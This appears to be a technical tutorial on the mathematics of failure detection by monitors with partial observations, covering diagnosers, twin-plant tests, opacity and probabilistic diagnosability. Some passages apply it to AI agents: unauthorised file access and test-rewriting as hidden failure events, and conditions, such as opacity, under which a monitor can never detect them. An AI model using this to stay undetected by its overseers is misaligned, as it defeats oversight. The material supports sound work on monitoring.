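# Guaranteed failure detection by monitors that see only part of an AI system

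## What a monitor sees and what it means to detect a failure

Failure diagnosis means working out, from a partial record of what a system did, whether something went wrong inside it. A monitor has to infer the failure from the events it receives and a model of how the system behaves, because no sensor or log records the failure directly. A system is diagnosable if this inference succeeds for every failure, or for nearly every failure in some exact sense. The first definitions of diagnosability came from control theory in 1995. *Diagnosability in Concurrent Probabilistic Systems* (Huang, 2013) mentions that engineers have used model-based diagnosis in the Livingstone software for spacecraft fault protection and in the TEAMS tools for the UH-60 helicopter. *Fault Diagnosis in Probabilistic Systems* (Haddad, 2016) adds the pacemaker, where an unhandled fault can kill the patient.

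Unlike ordinary monitoring practice, this theory yields proofs. A typical result is that the monitor will detect every failure if the system behaves as the model describes and the monitor receives specified signals. How useful this result is for a real machine, including an AI agent, depends on whether those two conditions hold.

### Systems, runs and a running example

A system here is a set of states together with events that lead from one state to another. A run is a sequence of states and events that begins in the initial state and may go on forever. Bertrand, Haddad and Lefaucheux (2014), in *Foundation of Diagnosis and Predictability in Probabilistic Systems*, divide the events into observable and unobservable ones, and single out one unobservable event, f, as the failure event. A run that contains f is a failed run, and any other run is failure-free. The monitor sees neither the states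 nor f. Huang points out that a monitor that could see f would have nothing to infer. He also treats all kinds of failure as a single event, so the monitor only has to determine whether a failure occurred, not which kind.

The running example is about as small as such a system can be. Bertrand and colleagues use a close variant of it, as does Huang. The system starts in state S, and its first step is hidden from the monitor. With probability 1/2 the failure event f takes it to state F, and with probability 1/2 a harmless event u takes it to state H. In H, the system is healthy and emits "a" at every step forever. In F, it has failed, and at each step it independently emits "b" with probability 0.1 and "a" with probability 0.9.

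Most of the theory also assumes that some event is always possible next, so runs never stop, and that no run contains an endless string of unobservable events. The second assumption is important because it excludes a system that fails and then produces nothing more that the monitor can observe.

For an AI agent, the failure event could be an unauthorised action, such as opening a credentials file that its task does not require or rewriting the tests instead of repairing the code. The observations could be logs of its tool calls, the text it outputs, or readings of its internal activations (the numbers its neural network computes on the way to an output). Which events are hidden depends on which of these the monitor receives. If a log records every file access, the monitor can observe the agent opening the credentials file and does not have to infer it. That event stays hidden if the log shows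 only that a script ran and finished without error. Similarly, a report that all tests pass could follow either an honest repair or a doctored test file. Whether anyone can write down an agent's states and events is a separate and harder question.

### What the monitor can infer

The observation is the part of a run that the monitor sees. In the running example, a run that fails and then emits "a", "a" and "b" has the observation "aab", because the monitor does not see the failure event f. An observation is ambiguous if both a failed run and a failure-free run could have produced it. For example, "aaa" is ambiguous because H and F can each emit three "a"s. Only F can emit "b", so "ab" must come from a failed run.

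A monitor can keep a belief set, which is the set of states the system could be in given everything observed so far. Bollig (2026) builds a monitor this way in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*. When a new symbol arrives, the monitor starts from each state in its current belief set and follows every transition that could have produced the symbol, including any hidden steps along the way. The states it reaches form the new belief set.

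In the running example, the belief set begins as {S}. The first "a" turns it into {H, F}, and it is still {H, F} after "aaa". With "ab", the "a" again gives {H, F}, but H has no transition that emits "b", so the "b" reduces the belief set to {F}. Every remaining state is a failed one, so the monitor can detect the failure with certainty.

This works because each state in the example determines whether a failure has happened. In some models, a machine may fail, resume its normal behaviour and pass through a state that healthy runs also visit. A belief set containing that state then doesn't determine whether a failure has happened. Bertrand and colleagues, like Huang, solve this by keeping two copies of every state, one for runs that have already failed and one for runs that have not, with f as the only transition from the second copy to the first. This permanently marks a run as failed without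 changing the system's behaviour.

After seeing "ab", the monitor can be certain of a failure only because the model rules out "b" from H. Its conclusions about unseen events are therefore only as reliable as the model's description of what a healthy system cannot do. Bollig notes that classical runtime monitoring, which uses no knowledge of the system's behaviour, corresponds to the most permissive model, a single state from which every event is possible at every step. Under that model, no monitor could detect a hidden failure, because every observation has a failure-free explanation.

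The belief set treats all possibilities alike. It is {H, F} after one "a" and still {H, F} after a thousand, although a thousand "a"s in a row would be a strange thing for a failed system to emit. To use that information the monitor needs a Markov model, in which every next step has a known probability that depends only on the current state. It can then compute the posterior, the probability that a failure has occurred given the observation. Lefaucheux, in *Accurate Approximate Diagnosis of (Controllable) Stochastic Systems*, defines it (under the name "failure proportion") as a ratio. For an observation w,

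$$P(\text{failure} \mid w) = \frac{P(\text{failed runs that produce } w)}{P(\text{all runs that produce } w)}.$$

In the running example, the system fails and then emits ten "a"s with probability 1/2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.174, and it stays healthy and emits ten "a"s with probability 1/2. After ten "a"s, the posterior probability of failure is therefore 0.174 / (0.174 + 0.5), or about 0.26, down from 0.5 at the start. After "ab" it is 1, which agrees with the belief set.

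The posterior probability of failure may never approach 0 or 1. In an example of Lefaucheux's, a system that has emitted "a" twice and then a "b" will emit only "b" from then on, whether or not it has failed, so the posterior stays at 0.4. A high posterior also doesn't mean that an observation is unambiguous. Haddad describes a system that emits "a" with probability 3/4 and "b" with probability 1/4 when healthy, and the reverse when failed. After the observation "abbb", the probability of failure is 9/10. But the system can emit any string of "a"s and "b"s whether it is healthy or failed, so every observation of it is ambiguous.

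### Memory and a clock

So far we have assumed that the monitor has perfect recall, meaning it uses its whole history of observations. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (Bollig, Függer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this matters. A healthy system shows the signal p at every step. When a failure occurs, p disappears for a single step and then returns for good. An observer with perfect recall notices the gap and is certain of the failure from then on, while an observer that looks only at the latest signal is certain only during the step without p.

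Huang calls perfect recall the optimal assumption about the observer's ability, and prefers it to an earlier approach that judged from the current observation alone. If a monitor with perfect recall cannot tell that a failure occurred, no monitor with the same signals can. A positive result applies only to monitors that retain enough of the past. They do not need the full history, because the current belief set is enough to determine whether a failure is certain. A model with n states has at most 2ⁿ belief sets, so the memory required is finite, though it can be large for a large model.

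Once the monitor's observations make it certain that a failure has occurred, further observations also leave it certain. Any run that matches the observations up to today also matches those up to yesterday, so if every run matching yesterday's observations contained a failure, every run matching today's does too.

The example with the missing p depends on something else that is easy to overlook, namely that the observer can tell that a step went by. Bollig distinguishes synchronous observation, where each step delivers something even if it is only a blank, from asynchronous observation, where steps with nothing to show vanish from the record. Huang puts a blank symbol in place of each unobservable event; Bertrand and colleagues delete the event altogether. Now delete the blank from the example. The observer receives an unbroken series of p's whether or not the system failed, and a failure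 that was detectable at once becomes undetectable for ever, on the same machine with the same sensors. (In the running example it makes no difference, because the healthy and the failed branch each begin with one hidden step.)

### Two demands on an alarm

Haddad requires a monitor to be sound and reactive. Soundness means that the monitor raises an alarm only if a failure has occurred, and reactivity means that every failure eventually leads to an alarm. Bertrand and colleagues call soundness "correctness".

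A monitor can easily be sound or reactive, but not both, without observing anything. A smoke detector with no battery is sound because it never gives a false alarm, and one that rings constantly is reactive because it will be ringing whenever there is a fire.

The difficulty comes from requiring both at once. A monitor is a function from observations to alarms; Bollig and colleagues define it this way, with output 0 or 1. If a failed run and a failure-free run produce the same observation, the monitor must give the same output on both, and an alarm would be false on the failure-free run. A sound monitor therefore has to stay silent on every such ambiguous observation, even when the system has failed.

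It follows that there is a best sound monitor: the one that raises an alarm as soon as every state in its belief set is a failed state. In the running example it is silent after "aaa" and raises an alarm after "ab". No other sound monitor can be earlier on any run, because an earlier alarm would fall on an ambiguous observation. And if this monitor misses a failure, all sound monitors miss it. Bollig and colleagues prove the matching equivalence for detection within a fixed number of steps D: a monitor that meets both demands exists if and only if, after every failure, the observer is certain of it within D steps. The question of whether a good monitor exists thus becomes a question about the model and the observations alone, which one can settle before building any monitor. (A designer can also relax soundness and accept a small probability that an alarm is false. Haddad's "abbb" suggests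 why one might want to.)

### How strong a guarantee

Reactivity, as stated above, is vague on two points: on which runs the alarm must come, and how soon.

The strictest guarantee is that the monitor detects the failure in every run that has one. A weaker guarantee is detection with probability one. Some failed runs may then stay undetected forever, but together they have probability zero, like the chance that a fair coin lands tails on every toss forever. Weaker still is detection with positive probability. Suppose a failure is equally likely to send a machine into a noisy fault that soon becomes detectable or a silent one that looks healthy forever. Even the best monitor will then catch only half of the failures. Bazille, Fabre and Genest, in *Complexity reduction techniques for quantified diagnosability of stochastic systems*, treat detection with probability one as the natural requirement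 for probabilistic systems. For systems that fall short of it, they describe "diagnosability degrees", which measure how likely detection is after a fault.

A guarantee can require an alarm within a fixed delay that is the same for all failures, or only that the alarm come eventually. Four small systems from Bollig's notes distinguish the cases. In each, a healthy system shows p at every step forever, and the observer has perfect recall and can count steps.

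| What the observer sees when the system fails | When the observer is certain |
|---|---|
| A blank at the failure itself, then p for ever | At once |
| p at the failure and for one more step, then r for ever | Within two steps |
| p at the failure and for any finite number of further steps, then r for ever | At some time, with no fixed limit |
| p at the failure and for ever after | Never |

In the system with no fixed limit, detection is certain only because the model assumes that a failed system eventually shows r. Without that assumption, a failed system could show p forever, just as a healthy one does. No finite amount of testing could confirm the assumption for a real machine, because a long wait for r is possible whether or not the assumption holds.

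The 1995 definition was the strictest on both points, requiring detection on every run and within a fixed delay. Besides ensuring speed, a fixed delay makes the absence of an alarm informative. If every failure raises an alarm within D steps and no alarm has sounded, then the system was still healthy D steps ago. Bollig proves that a single observer can detect every failure within D steps exactly when, on every healthy run, it can certify that the system was still healthy D steps ago. Without a fixed delay, such certification can be impossible. In the system that shows r only after some unknown wait, for example, even a million steps of p do not rule out a failure at the first step.

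## Certain detection within a fixed delay, 1995 to 2001

Sampath, Sengupta, Lafortune, Sinnamohideen and Teneketzis gave the strictest guarantee its exact form in 1995. They worked on what engineers call discrete-event systems, meaning machines whose state changes only when an event occurs. Let L be the set of all finite runs of the system, each written as its string of events, and let P(s) be the observation that the run s produces. The system is L-diagnosable if

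$$\exists n\;\; \forall s \in L \text{ ending in } f\;\; \forall t \text{ with } st \in L:\quad |t| \geq n \;\Rightarrow\; \big(\forall w \in L:\; P(w) = P(st) \Rightarrow f \in w\big).$$

Here s is a run that has just failed, t is what the system does next, and w is any run consistent with what the monitor has seen. The formula requires a number n such that, once the system has taken n steps after a failure, every run matching the observation contains a failure. The belief set then contains only failed states. Because n comes first in the formula, the same delay must work for all failures. The formula contains no probabilities, so a single failed run that is still ambiguous after n steps breaks the guarantee, even if that run is very unlikely.

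The last part of the formula compares runs with one another, because an engineer can't tell from the log of one failed run whether some healthy run would have left the same log. Ordinary temporal logic evaluates each run separately, so Zhao, Yin and Li (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, write diagnosability in HyperLTL, a logic whose formulas can refer to several runs at once.

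### Systems that stop and systems that go quiet

The definition relies on the two assumptions introduced earlier, that runs never stop and that no cycle of the model consists only of hidden events. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Yin, 2019) lists both as standard.

A system can satisfy the definition even when the monitor cannot detect its failures. Suppose the running example changes so that the system stops when it fails, with no event possible in F. No run then continues past the failure, so the condition on continuations of length 1 or more holds trivially, and the system satisfies the definition with n = 1. But the monitor receives nothing, and without a clock it cannot tell the stopped system from a healthy one that has not yet emitted its first "a".

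A modeller can repair this by letting a stopped system repeat an idle event forever, but must then decide whether the monitor observes that event. A monitor that checks for a regular heartbeat in effect observes the idle event as a missing beat, so it can detect the failure after one step. If the idle event is hidden, the repaired model breaks the other assumption.

If a system can repeat a cycle of hidden steps, the number of steps no longer measures how much evidence the monitor has received. Suppose the failed system can emit only "b", which would reveal the failure at once, but can also take a hidden step from F back to F as often as it likes. For every n there is then a failed run with n further steps and an empty observation, so the system is not L-diagnosable, even though any symbol it emitted after the failure would expose it. Without hidden cycles, a model with m states can take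 at most m − 1 hidden steps in a row, since one more would return it to a state it had already visited, so a long enough stretch of steps always produces new observations.

### The diagnoser

Sampath and colleagues tested for diagnosability by building what they called a diagnoser. It is the belief-set monitor from the previous section, computed in advance for every possible observation. It also labels each state in a belief set as failed or healthy.

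A three-state machine is enough to show the construction. The machine is healthy in state 0, where it can either emit "a" and stay or fail silently and move to state 1. From state 1 it emits "a" and moves to state 2, where it emits "c" forever.

The diagnoser starts with the belief set {0}. When an "a" arrives, the machine may have emitted it in state 0 and stayed there, or it may have failed silently just before and emitted the "a" on its way from 1 to 2. The new belief set is {0, 2}. Another "a" can only have come from state 0 or from a fresh failure, because state 2 does not emit "a", and the result is {0, 2} again. A "c" can only come from state 2, so it leads to {2}, where the alarm sounds. The whole diagnoser has three belief sets:

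| Belief set | After "a" | After "c" |
|---|---|---|
| {0} | {0, 2} | cannot occur |
| {0, 2} | {0, 2} | {2} |
| {2} | cannot occur | {2} |

The entry that leads from {0, 2} back to {0, 2} is a cycle of length one, and an observer who receives only "a"s stays in it forever, unsure whether the machine has failed. The machine is still L-diagnosable with n = 2, because after any failure it emits one "a" and then "c". The observer can never rule out that the machine has just failed, but this uncertainty is harmless because the next step would reveal a real failure.

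If the machine may instead emit either "a" or "c" at every step in state 2, the three belief sets and the cycle at {0, 2} stay the same. The only new entry in the table is that {2} stays {2} after an "a". But the machine can now fail and then emit only "a" for any number of steps, which keeps the diagnoser in the cycle, so no n is large enough.

A cycle of ambiguous belief sets prevents guaranteed detection only if a failed run and a healthy run can both follow it forever. Sampath and colleagues called such a cycle indeterminate. To find one, the engineer has to examine the system as well as the diagnoser. Yin does this by running the two side by side and searching for a cycle in which the system has already failed but the belief set still contains a healthy state. State 2 together with {0, 2} forms such a cycle under "a" in the modified machine, but not in the original, where state 2 cannot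 emit "a".

The number of belief sets in this test can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Consider a machine that emits "a"s and "b"s in any order while it is healthy. It may fail silently just before any "b", after which it emits that "b" and k − 1 more symbols that look like healthy output, and then only "c". Every "b" among the last k symbols could have followed a failure, and each of those possible failures would have brought the machine to a different state by now. The belief set must therefore record which of the last k symbols were "b"s, and there are 2ᵏ such patterns. With k = 30, the model has 32 states and its diagnoser has more than a billion. Yet the machine is easy to diagnose, since a monitor that just waits for a "c" does exactly as well.

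Using this method to check beforehand whether a monitor will always succeed requires an exponential amount of computation. Running the monitor does not, because, as Yin points out, each update of the belief set takes little computation.

### Two copies of the model

*A polynomial algorithm for testing diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2001) gives a test that avoids the exponential complexity of the diagnoser. Miao, Jančar and colleagues credit the paper with composing the system with a copy of itself, a structure now usually called a twin plant. Yin traces the structure to earlier work on whether a controller can distinguish two states that require different actions.

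When L-diagnosability fails, it is always because a healthy run looks the same to the monitor as a failed one. A search for two such runs only has to track a pair of states, the current state of each run, instead of complete belief sets.

The twin construction starts both copies in the initial state. Either copy may take a hidden event alone, but both must take an observable event together. If the monitor's sensor confuses two observable events, as Zhao and colleagues allow, the copies may take different events as long as they look the same to the monitor. The construction therefore reaches exactly the pairs of states that two runs with the same observation can reach. The system is not L-diagnosable if and only if the construction contains a cycle in which one copy has failed and the other is healthy.

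In the running example, both copies start in S. The first takes the hidden failure event f, which gives the pair (F, S), and the second takes the harmless hidden event u, which gives (F, H). The copies cannot emit "b" together, because H has no "b", but both can emit "a", which returns them to (F, H). This is the cycle that the test checks for. Repeating it n times produces a failed run and a healthy run that both show n "a"s. Since this works for every n, the running example is not L-diagnosable. A failed system emits fifty "a"s in a row with probability only 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent, but the definition does not take probability into account.

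On the three-state machine, the construction distinguishes the two versions that had almost the same diagnoser. From (0, 0), the first copy fails and the pair becomes (1, 0). Both copies then emit "a", and the pair becomes (2, 0). In the original machine the search ends there, because state 2 emits only "c" and state 0 cannot emit "c". The second copy could also fail, but the search is not concerned with pairs in which both copies have failed. In the modified machine both copies can emit "a" at (2, 0), which closes a cycle.

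The construction also bounds the delay. Suppose it contains m pairs with one failed and one healthy copy, and these pairs form no cycle. A failed run that is still ambiguous follows a path through these pairs and cannot visit any of them twice, so it stays ambiguous for at most m − 1 steps after the failure, and the observer is certain by step m. In the original three-state machine, the pairs are (1, 0) and (2, 0), so m is 2, which is the delay found above. A system with N states, each marked as failed or healthy, has at most N²/4 such pairs.

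The assumption about hidden cycles also matters here. A machine that emits "b" as soon as it has failed, and never before, is diagnosable even if it can loop through hidden steps while healthy. In the twin construction, however, the healthy copy can repeat its hidden loop while the failed copy takes no steps, which produces a cycle with one failed and one healthy copy. A test that looked only for such cycles would wrongly reject the machine. Yin corrects the test for models with hidden cycles by counting only cycles in which the failed copy takes at least one step.

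The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of states. The machine with 32 states and a billion belief sets has at most 1,024 pairs to search. The test therefore needs little computation relative to the size of the list of states, but that list may be enormous. Ten components with ten states each can combine into ten billion states, and an engineer who describes the system component by component may never be able to list them all.

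### Detection without a fixed delay

Yin states the 1995 definition with the number n chosen after the failed run s, so each failed run may have its own delay. In general, this is a weaker requirement than one delay for all failed runs. For example, a machine might count its healthy steps and, when it fails, show healthy output for exactly that many further steps before emitting a "c" that reveals the failure. If it fails after k healthy steps, the monitor becomes certain k + 1 steps later, so every delay is finite but no single number bounds them all. Yoo and Garcia, in *Event Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Uniformly and Nonuniformly Bounded Diagnosis Delays*, study notions of this weaker kind and give a polynomial-time test for one of them.

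The counting machine needs unlimited memory. In a model with finitely many states, the two versions of the definition agree: if every failure is eventually detected on every run, some fixed delay is long enough for all of them. The twin construction shows why. If no fixed delay worked, some ambiguous failed run would continue for more steps than there are pairs of states, so the two copies would return to a pair they had already visited. Repeating that cycle for ever would give a single failed run that the observer never recognises. Bollig remarks that the classical tests rest on this equivalence.

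One of the four small systems in Bollig's notes seems to contradict it. After a failure, this system shows p for some finite number of steps and then r forever. It has finitely many states and every failure in it is eventually detected, yet no fixed delay is long enough to guarantee detection.

The explanation is that the model excludes a run that its transitions allow. The system needs three states: a healthy state that repeats p, a failed state that also repeats p, and a failed state that repeats r. In the twin construction, the healthy state and the first failed state form a pair with a cycle under p, exactly as in the system whose failure never shows. The transitions alone would therefore allow the failed system to show p for ever. Bollig excludes that run by using a Büchi automaton, which admits an infinite run only if it visits marked states infinitely often. The failed state that repeats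 p is unmarked, so a run may stay in it for any finite time but not for ever.

Any finite model that guarantees eventual detection without a fixed delay needs an exclusion like this one because, by the argument above, its transitions always allow some failed run to stay ambiguous forever. The exclusion rests on the assumption that some event, here the switch to r, cannot be postponed forever, which computer scientists call a fairness assumption. This can be reasonable, for instance when an operating system is built to give every waiting process its turn, but justifying it requires knowledge of the mechanism. If we add to the running example the assumption that a failed system must emit "b" at some point, every failure in it eventually becomes certain too, still without any limit on the wait.

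### Knowledge and its opposite

Bollig writes these guarantees as statements about what the observer knows. Eventual detection becomes the formula

$$\mathsf{G}\,(f \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{K}\,\mathsf{P}\,f).$$

The operator G means "at every point of every run", F means "now or at some later point", and P means "now or at some earlier point". K means "the observer knows", and the observer knows a statement exactly when it is true on every run with the same observations so far. The formula therefore means that whenever the failure occurs, the observer will at some point know that it has occurred. Replacing F with "after D steps" gives the formula for detection within a fixed delay. Huang's 2013 knowledge formulas add probabilities.

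The notation makes it easy to state the guarantee for several monitors that do not share what they see. Bollig requires that, D steps after a failure, at least one of them knows of it. In one of his examples, every failure sends a signal to exactly one of two monitors, so one of them is certain of the failure a step later. But while the system is healthy, neither monitor can ever be certain that it was healthy D steps ago, because a signal might have gone to the other one. A single observer that can detect failures in this way can always confirm past health too, and vice versa. These two monitors could do both if they pooled their observations.

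The opposite of diagnosability is opacity. It requires that the observer can never learn that the event happened:

$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathsf{K}\,\mathsf{P}\,f.$$

Opacity comes from security research, where the event is a secret and the observer is an eavesdropper. Zhao and colleagues describe it as plausible deniability, because everything the eavesdropper sees has an innocent explanation. Bollig gives the example of a system that lets others see logins and access to public files but never lets them be sure that someone has opened a confidential file. If access to the confidential file is opaque, a monitor that receives the same log as the eavesdropper cannot be sure of unauthorised access either.

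The definition only requires hiding that the event has happened, so an observer of an opaque system may still learn that it has not. For secrets such as health status, where a "no" can be as revealing as a "yes", Bollig mentions a stricter version that conceals both.

A system that is not diagnosable need not be opaque. Eventual detection fails if the observer never learns of the failure on at least one run where it occurs, whereas opacity requires that the observer never learn of it on any run. The running example is neither diagnosable nor opaque, because the observer never detects the failure if the failed system emits "a" forever, but does detect it if the system emits "ab".

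A fairness assumption would make the running example eventually diagnosable, but other systems stay in between even then. Combine two of Bollig's systems into a machine that, when it fails, either shows p for ever or shows p once more and then r for ever. Failures of the first sort never come to light and failures of the second sort always do, so the machine is neither diagnosable nor opaque. (A system in which the failure event can never occur is trivially both.)

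Opacity is also harder to test. Yin notes that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that a polynomial-time test is very unlikely to exist. The twin construction does not help, because it searches for one failed run that some healthy run matches, while opacity requires a healthy match for every failed run. Bollig's proof of hardness uses this difference. He takes an arbitrary finite automaton, a device that accepts or rejects strings of symbols, and builds a system with a secret branch and a public branch. The secret branch begins with the hidden event and can then emit any string. The public branch can emit only the strings that the automaton accepts. An observer who saw a rejected string would know that the hidden event had occurred, since only the secret branch could have emitted that string. The system is therefore opaque exactly when the automaton accepts every string, and deciding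 this was already known to be PSPACE-complete.

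## Detection with probability one, 2005 to 2008

The running example is not L-diagnosable, even though a failed system emits a hundred "a"s in a row only about once in 38,000 times. Most engineers would ignore such an unlikely run. In *Diagnosability of stochastic discrete-event systems*, Thorsley and Teneketzis (2005) proposed two weaker guarantees that take such probabilities into account, and illustrated them on heating and ventilation systems.

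### Two weaker guarantees

Their system is a Markov model, in which the probability of a finite run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Take a run s that has just failed, and consider everything the system might do in the next n steps. Some of these continuations t leave the observation ambiguous. The system is A-diagnosable if their total probability shrinks to zero as n grows. Thorsley, Yoo and Garcia, in *Diagnosability of Stochastic Discrete-Event Systems Under Unreliable Observations*, restate the 2005 definition in a form equivalent to this one, where Pr is probability and P(st) is again the observation that the run st produces:

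$$\forall \varepsilon > 0\;\; \exists N\;\; \forall s \in L \text{ ending in } f\;\; \forall n \geq N:\quad \Pr\big(P(st) \text{ is ambiguous} \;\big|\; s,\ |t| = n\big) < \varepsilon.$$

For any tolerance ε, say 1%, there must be a delay N after which fewer than 1% of failures are still undetected. A smaller tolerance may need a longer delay, but for a given tolerance the same N has to work for every failure. The probability of missing a failure is conditional on the failure having happened, so the requirement is just as strict for rare failures. If a failure occurs once in a million runs, the monitor must still detect it in more than 99% of the runs where it occurs.

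After a failure in the running example, the observation stays ambiguous only while the system emits nothing but "a", so the chance of no detection after n steps is 0.9ⁿ. This falls below 1% at 44 steps and below 0.1% at 66. It falls below any tolerance above zero after enough steps, so the example is A-diagnosable. The average wait for the first "b" is 10 steps, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. *Diagnosability Degree of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* shows that the average and standard deviation are easy to compute for the diagnosable part of any system. *Diagnosis of Stochastic Systems* introduces a similar average, called latency, for choosing between monitors that cost about the same.

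A-diagnosability relaxes only the demand that the monitor react to every failure; the monitor must still be sound. The second guarantee, AA-diagnosability, relaxes soundness as well. It lets the monitor raise an alarm once the posterior probability of failure exceeds a threshold α, and requires this to work for every threshold below 1:

$$\forall \varepsilon > 0\;\; \forall \alpha < 1\;\; \exists N\;\; \forall s \in L \text{ ending in } f\;\; \forall n \geq N:\quad \Pr\big(\Pr(\text{failure} \mid P(st)) \leq \alpha \;\big|\; s,\ |t| = n\big) < \varepsilon.$$

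Every A-diagnosable system is AA-diagnosable, because the posterior is 1 once the observer is certain. The converse is false, as Haddad's system shows. Every observation in it is ambiguous, so a sound monitor never raises an alarm. But about three quarters of the symbols in a long failed run are "b"s, compared with one quarter in a healthy run, so the posterior approaches 1 with probability one. A user who accepts one false alarm in a hundred can set α to 0.99 and will eventually detect the failure, though designing such alarms well is a problem in statistics.

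### From a chance of detection to probability one

A system is A-diagnosable if detecting a failure always remains possible. In that case, according to *Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* (Masopust and Yin, 2017), the probability of detection approaches one as the run gets longer.

Detection has to remain possible throughout the run. In the earlier machine whose failures are equally likely to be noisy or silent, detection becomes impossible as soon as the machine enters the silent mode.

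The proof tracks both the state of the system and the observer's belief set, because the same signal may make an observer with one belief set certain that a failure has occurred but leave an observer with another uncertain. Suppose there are numbers p > 0 and k such that, from every pair of state and belief set that can arise after a failure, the observer becomes certain within k steps with probability at least p.

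Divide the time after the failure into blocks of k steps. The first block ends without detection with probability at most 1 − p. If it does, the system and the observer are in another pair that can arise after a failure, so the second block also ends without detection with probability at most 1 − p, whatever happened in the first. The chance that both blocks pass without detection is at most (1 − p)², and for m blocks

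$$\Pr(\text{no detection within } mk \text{ steps}) \leq (1-p)^m.$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as m grows. For any tolerance ε, we can choose m large enough that (1 − p)ᵐ is below ε and take N = mk. This N doesn't depend on which failure occurred, so the system is A-diagnosable.

To find p and k, we choose for each pair a continuation that makes the observer certain, which exists because detection is never impossible. A finite model has finitely many pairs, so the chosen continuations have a maximum length, k, and a minimum probability, p. An observer who has become certain of a failure stays certain, so continuations shorter than k also work.

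In the running example k is 1 and p is 0.1, since every step after a failure has a 10% chance of revealing it. The bound is then exactly 0.9ᵐ. For other systems p can be tiny. For example, a failed machine might secretly toss a fair coin at every step, emitting "a" until it gets twenty heads in a row and then emitting "b". A healthy machine emits only "a". Detection is always possible and so has probability one, but the average wait is about 2.1 million tosses. The machine needs only a couple of dozen states, so even for a small model the guarantee may have no practical use until someone computes the delay.

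Thorsley and Teneketzis built their test on the same idea. They attached probabilities to the 1995 diagnoser, which turns the pairs of state and belief set into the states of a Markov chain. A pair is recurrent if the chain, after visiting it, returns with probability one, and transient otherwise. Liu, Qiu and colleagues, in *Decentralized Failure Diagnosis of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems*, quote the lemma behind the test, that the probability of still being in a transient pair after n steps goes to zero as n grows. Only recurrent pairs matter in the long run, so the system is A-diagnosable if and only if every recurrent pair with a failed state has a belief set containing only failed states.

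In the running example, the failed state F with the belief set {H, F} is a transient pair, because each step has a 10% chance of producing a "b", which permanently changes the belief set to {F}. The only recurrent pair with a failed state is F with {F}, so the example passes. The twin construction rejected it because two copies of the system could circle through (F, H) forever. That cycle still exists, but the failed copy will leave it with probability one.

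Thorsley and Teneketzis gave only a sufficient condition for AA-diagnosability, namely that no belief set contains a healthy state and a failed state that are both recurrent there. Haddad's system violates this condition but is still AA-diagnosable.

### What the proof assumes

The proof requires a finite model with fixed probabilities. Without these, detection can remain possible at every step and still fail half the time. Suppose that a failed machine emits "b" with probability 1/4 at its first step, 1/9 at its second, 1/16 at its third and so on, and otherwise emits "a", which is all that a healthy machine ever emits. The chance that it never emits "b" is

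$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{8}{9} \times \tfrac{15}{16} \times \cdots = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Each step has some chance of detection, but the chances shrink so quickly that no single p is below all of them. A model of this machine needs either probabilities that change over time or infinitely many states to count the steps since the failure. A fault whose symptoms fade behaves like this. A modeller who measured the rate of "b" soon after the failure and assumed it stayed constant would wrongly conclude that detection is guaranteed.

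Finiteness is also why the definition can require one delay for all failures. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, in a finite model, A-diagnosability is equivalent to the simpler requirement that undetected failed runs have total probability zero. In an infinite model, the simpler requirement can hold without A-diagnosability, as it does for the counting machine from the previous section once we give it probabilities. That machine reveals every failure, but there is no common limit on the delay.

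The third assumption is that the run never ends. If the operator switches the system off T steps after a failure, the chance of missing the failure in the running example is 0.9ᵀ. This chance is negligible after a few hundred steps, but it is 90% if the failure occurs one step before the end. A guarantee of detection with probability one is therefore of little use for a system that performs short tasks, unless the evidence arrives quickly or the monitor can keep observing afterwards.

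Whether a finite system is A-diagnosable does not depend on the exact probabilities, because the proof uses only the fact that certain steps have positive probability. If a failed system emits "b" with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, detection still has probability one, but the wait for a 99% chance of detection grows from 44 steps to 459. An engineer who gets the rates wrong will therefore misjudge the delay, while one who is wrong about which events are possible may lose the guarantee altogether. AA-diagnosability can depend on the rates themselves. If both branches of Haddad's system emitted "a" with probability 3/4, for example, no amount of observation would tell them apart.

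### The posterior during a long silence

While a failed system in the running example emits only "a", the observer's posterior moves in the wrong direction. After n "a"s it is

$$\Pr(\text{failure} \mid n \text{ "a"s}) = \frac{0.9^n}{1 + 0.9^n},$$

which is 0.26 after ten steps, as computed earlier, and just under 0.01 after 44. So in the 1% of failures that are still undetected at that point, the observer is 99% confident that the system is healthy. The observer isn't making a mistake, because a long string of "a"s is much more likely to come from a healthy system. But someone who waited for the posterior to rise gradually before a detection would be disappointed. It falls at every step until the first "b" and then jumps to 1.

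The two figures of 99% are different probabilities, and they agree here only because failure and health were equally likely at the start. The first is the probability that a failure is detected within 44 steps, regardless of how common failures are. The second is the probability that a system silent for 44 steps is healthy, which depends on how common failures are. A monitor that detects 99% of failures therefore does not by itself justify 99% confidence in a system that has raised no alarm. If 99% of systems failed at the first step, a system that had produced 44 "a"s would still have about a 49% chance of having failed.

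A-diagnosability alone also doesn't allow us to infer from a monitor's silence that the system was healthy in the past, whereas a fixed detection delay does. Bertrand and colleagues point out that, in a close variant of the running example, the healthy run has probability 1/2 and remains ambiguous however long it is observed.

### Sensors that miss events or report the wrong one

In the models so far, an observable event always produces the same signal. Thorsley and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2008 because of their work on nuclear facilities, where sensors are hard to place and adding more can degrade the plant's performance. In their model, a sensor can miss an event, so that the monitor receives nothing, or misreport it as a different event.

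Thorsley and colleagues move the sensor's errors into the model of the system. Suppose a failed system emits "b" with probability 0.1, and the sensor reports a "b" correctly with probability 0.8, mistakes it for an "a" with probability 0.1 and misses it with probability 0.1. The new model replaces the single transition for "b" with three: a reported "b" with probability 0.08, a reported "a" with probability 0.01 and a hidden step with probability 0.01. The new model has a perfect sensor, and they prove that it is A-diagnosable exactly when the original system with the faulty sensor is, and that the same holds for AA-diagnosability.

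The running example is still A-diagnosable with this sensor. Once the system has failed, the monitor has an 8% chance of detecting the failure at each step instead of 10%. The chance of no detection after n steps is therefore 0.92ⁿ, and reaching a 99% chance of detection takes 56 steps instead of 44. Missed signals only delay detection here because the failed system keeps producing new ones.

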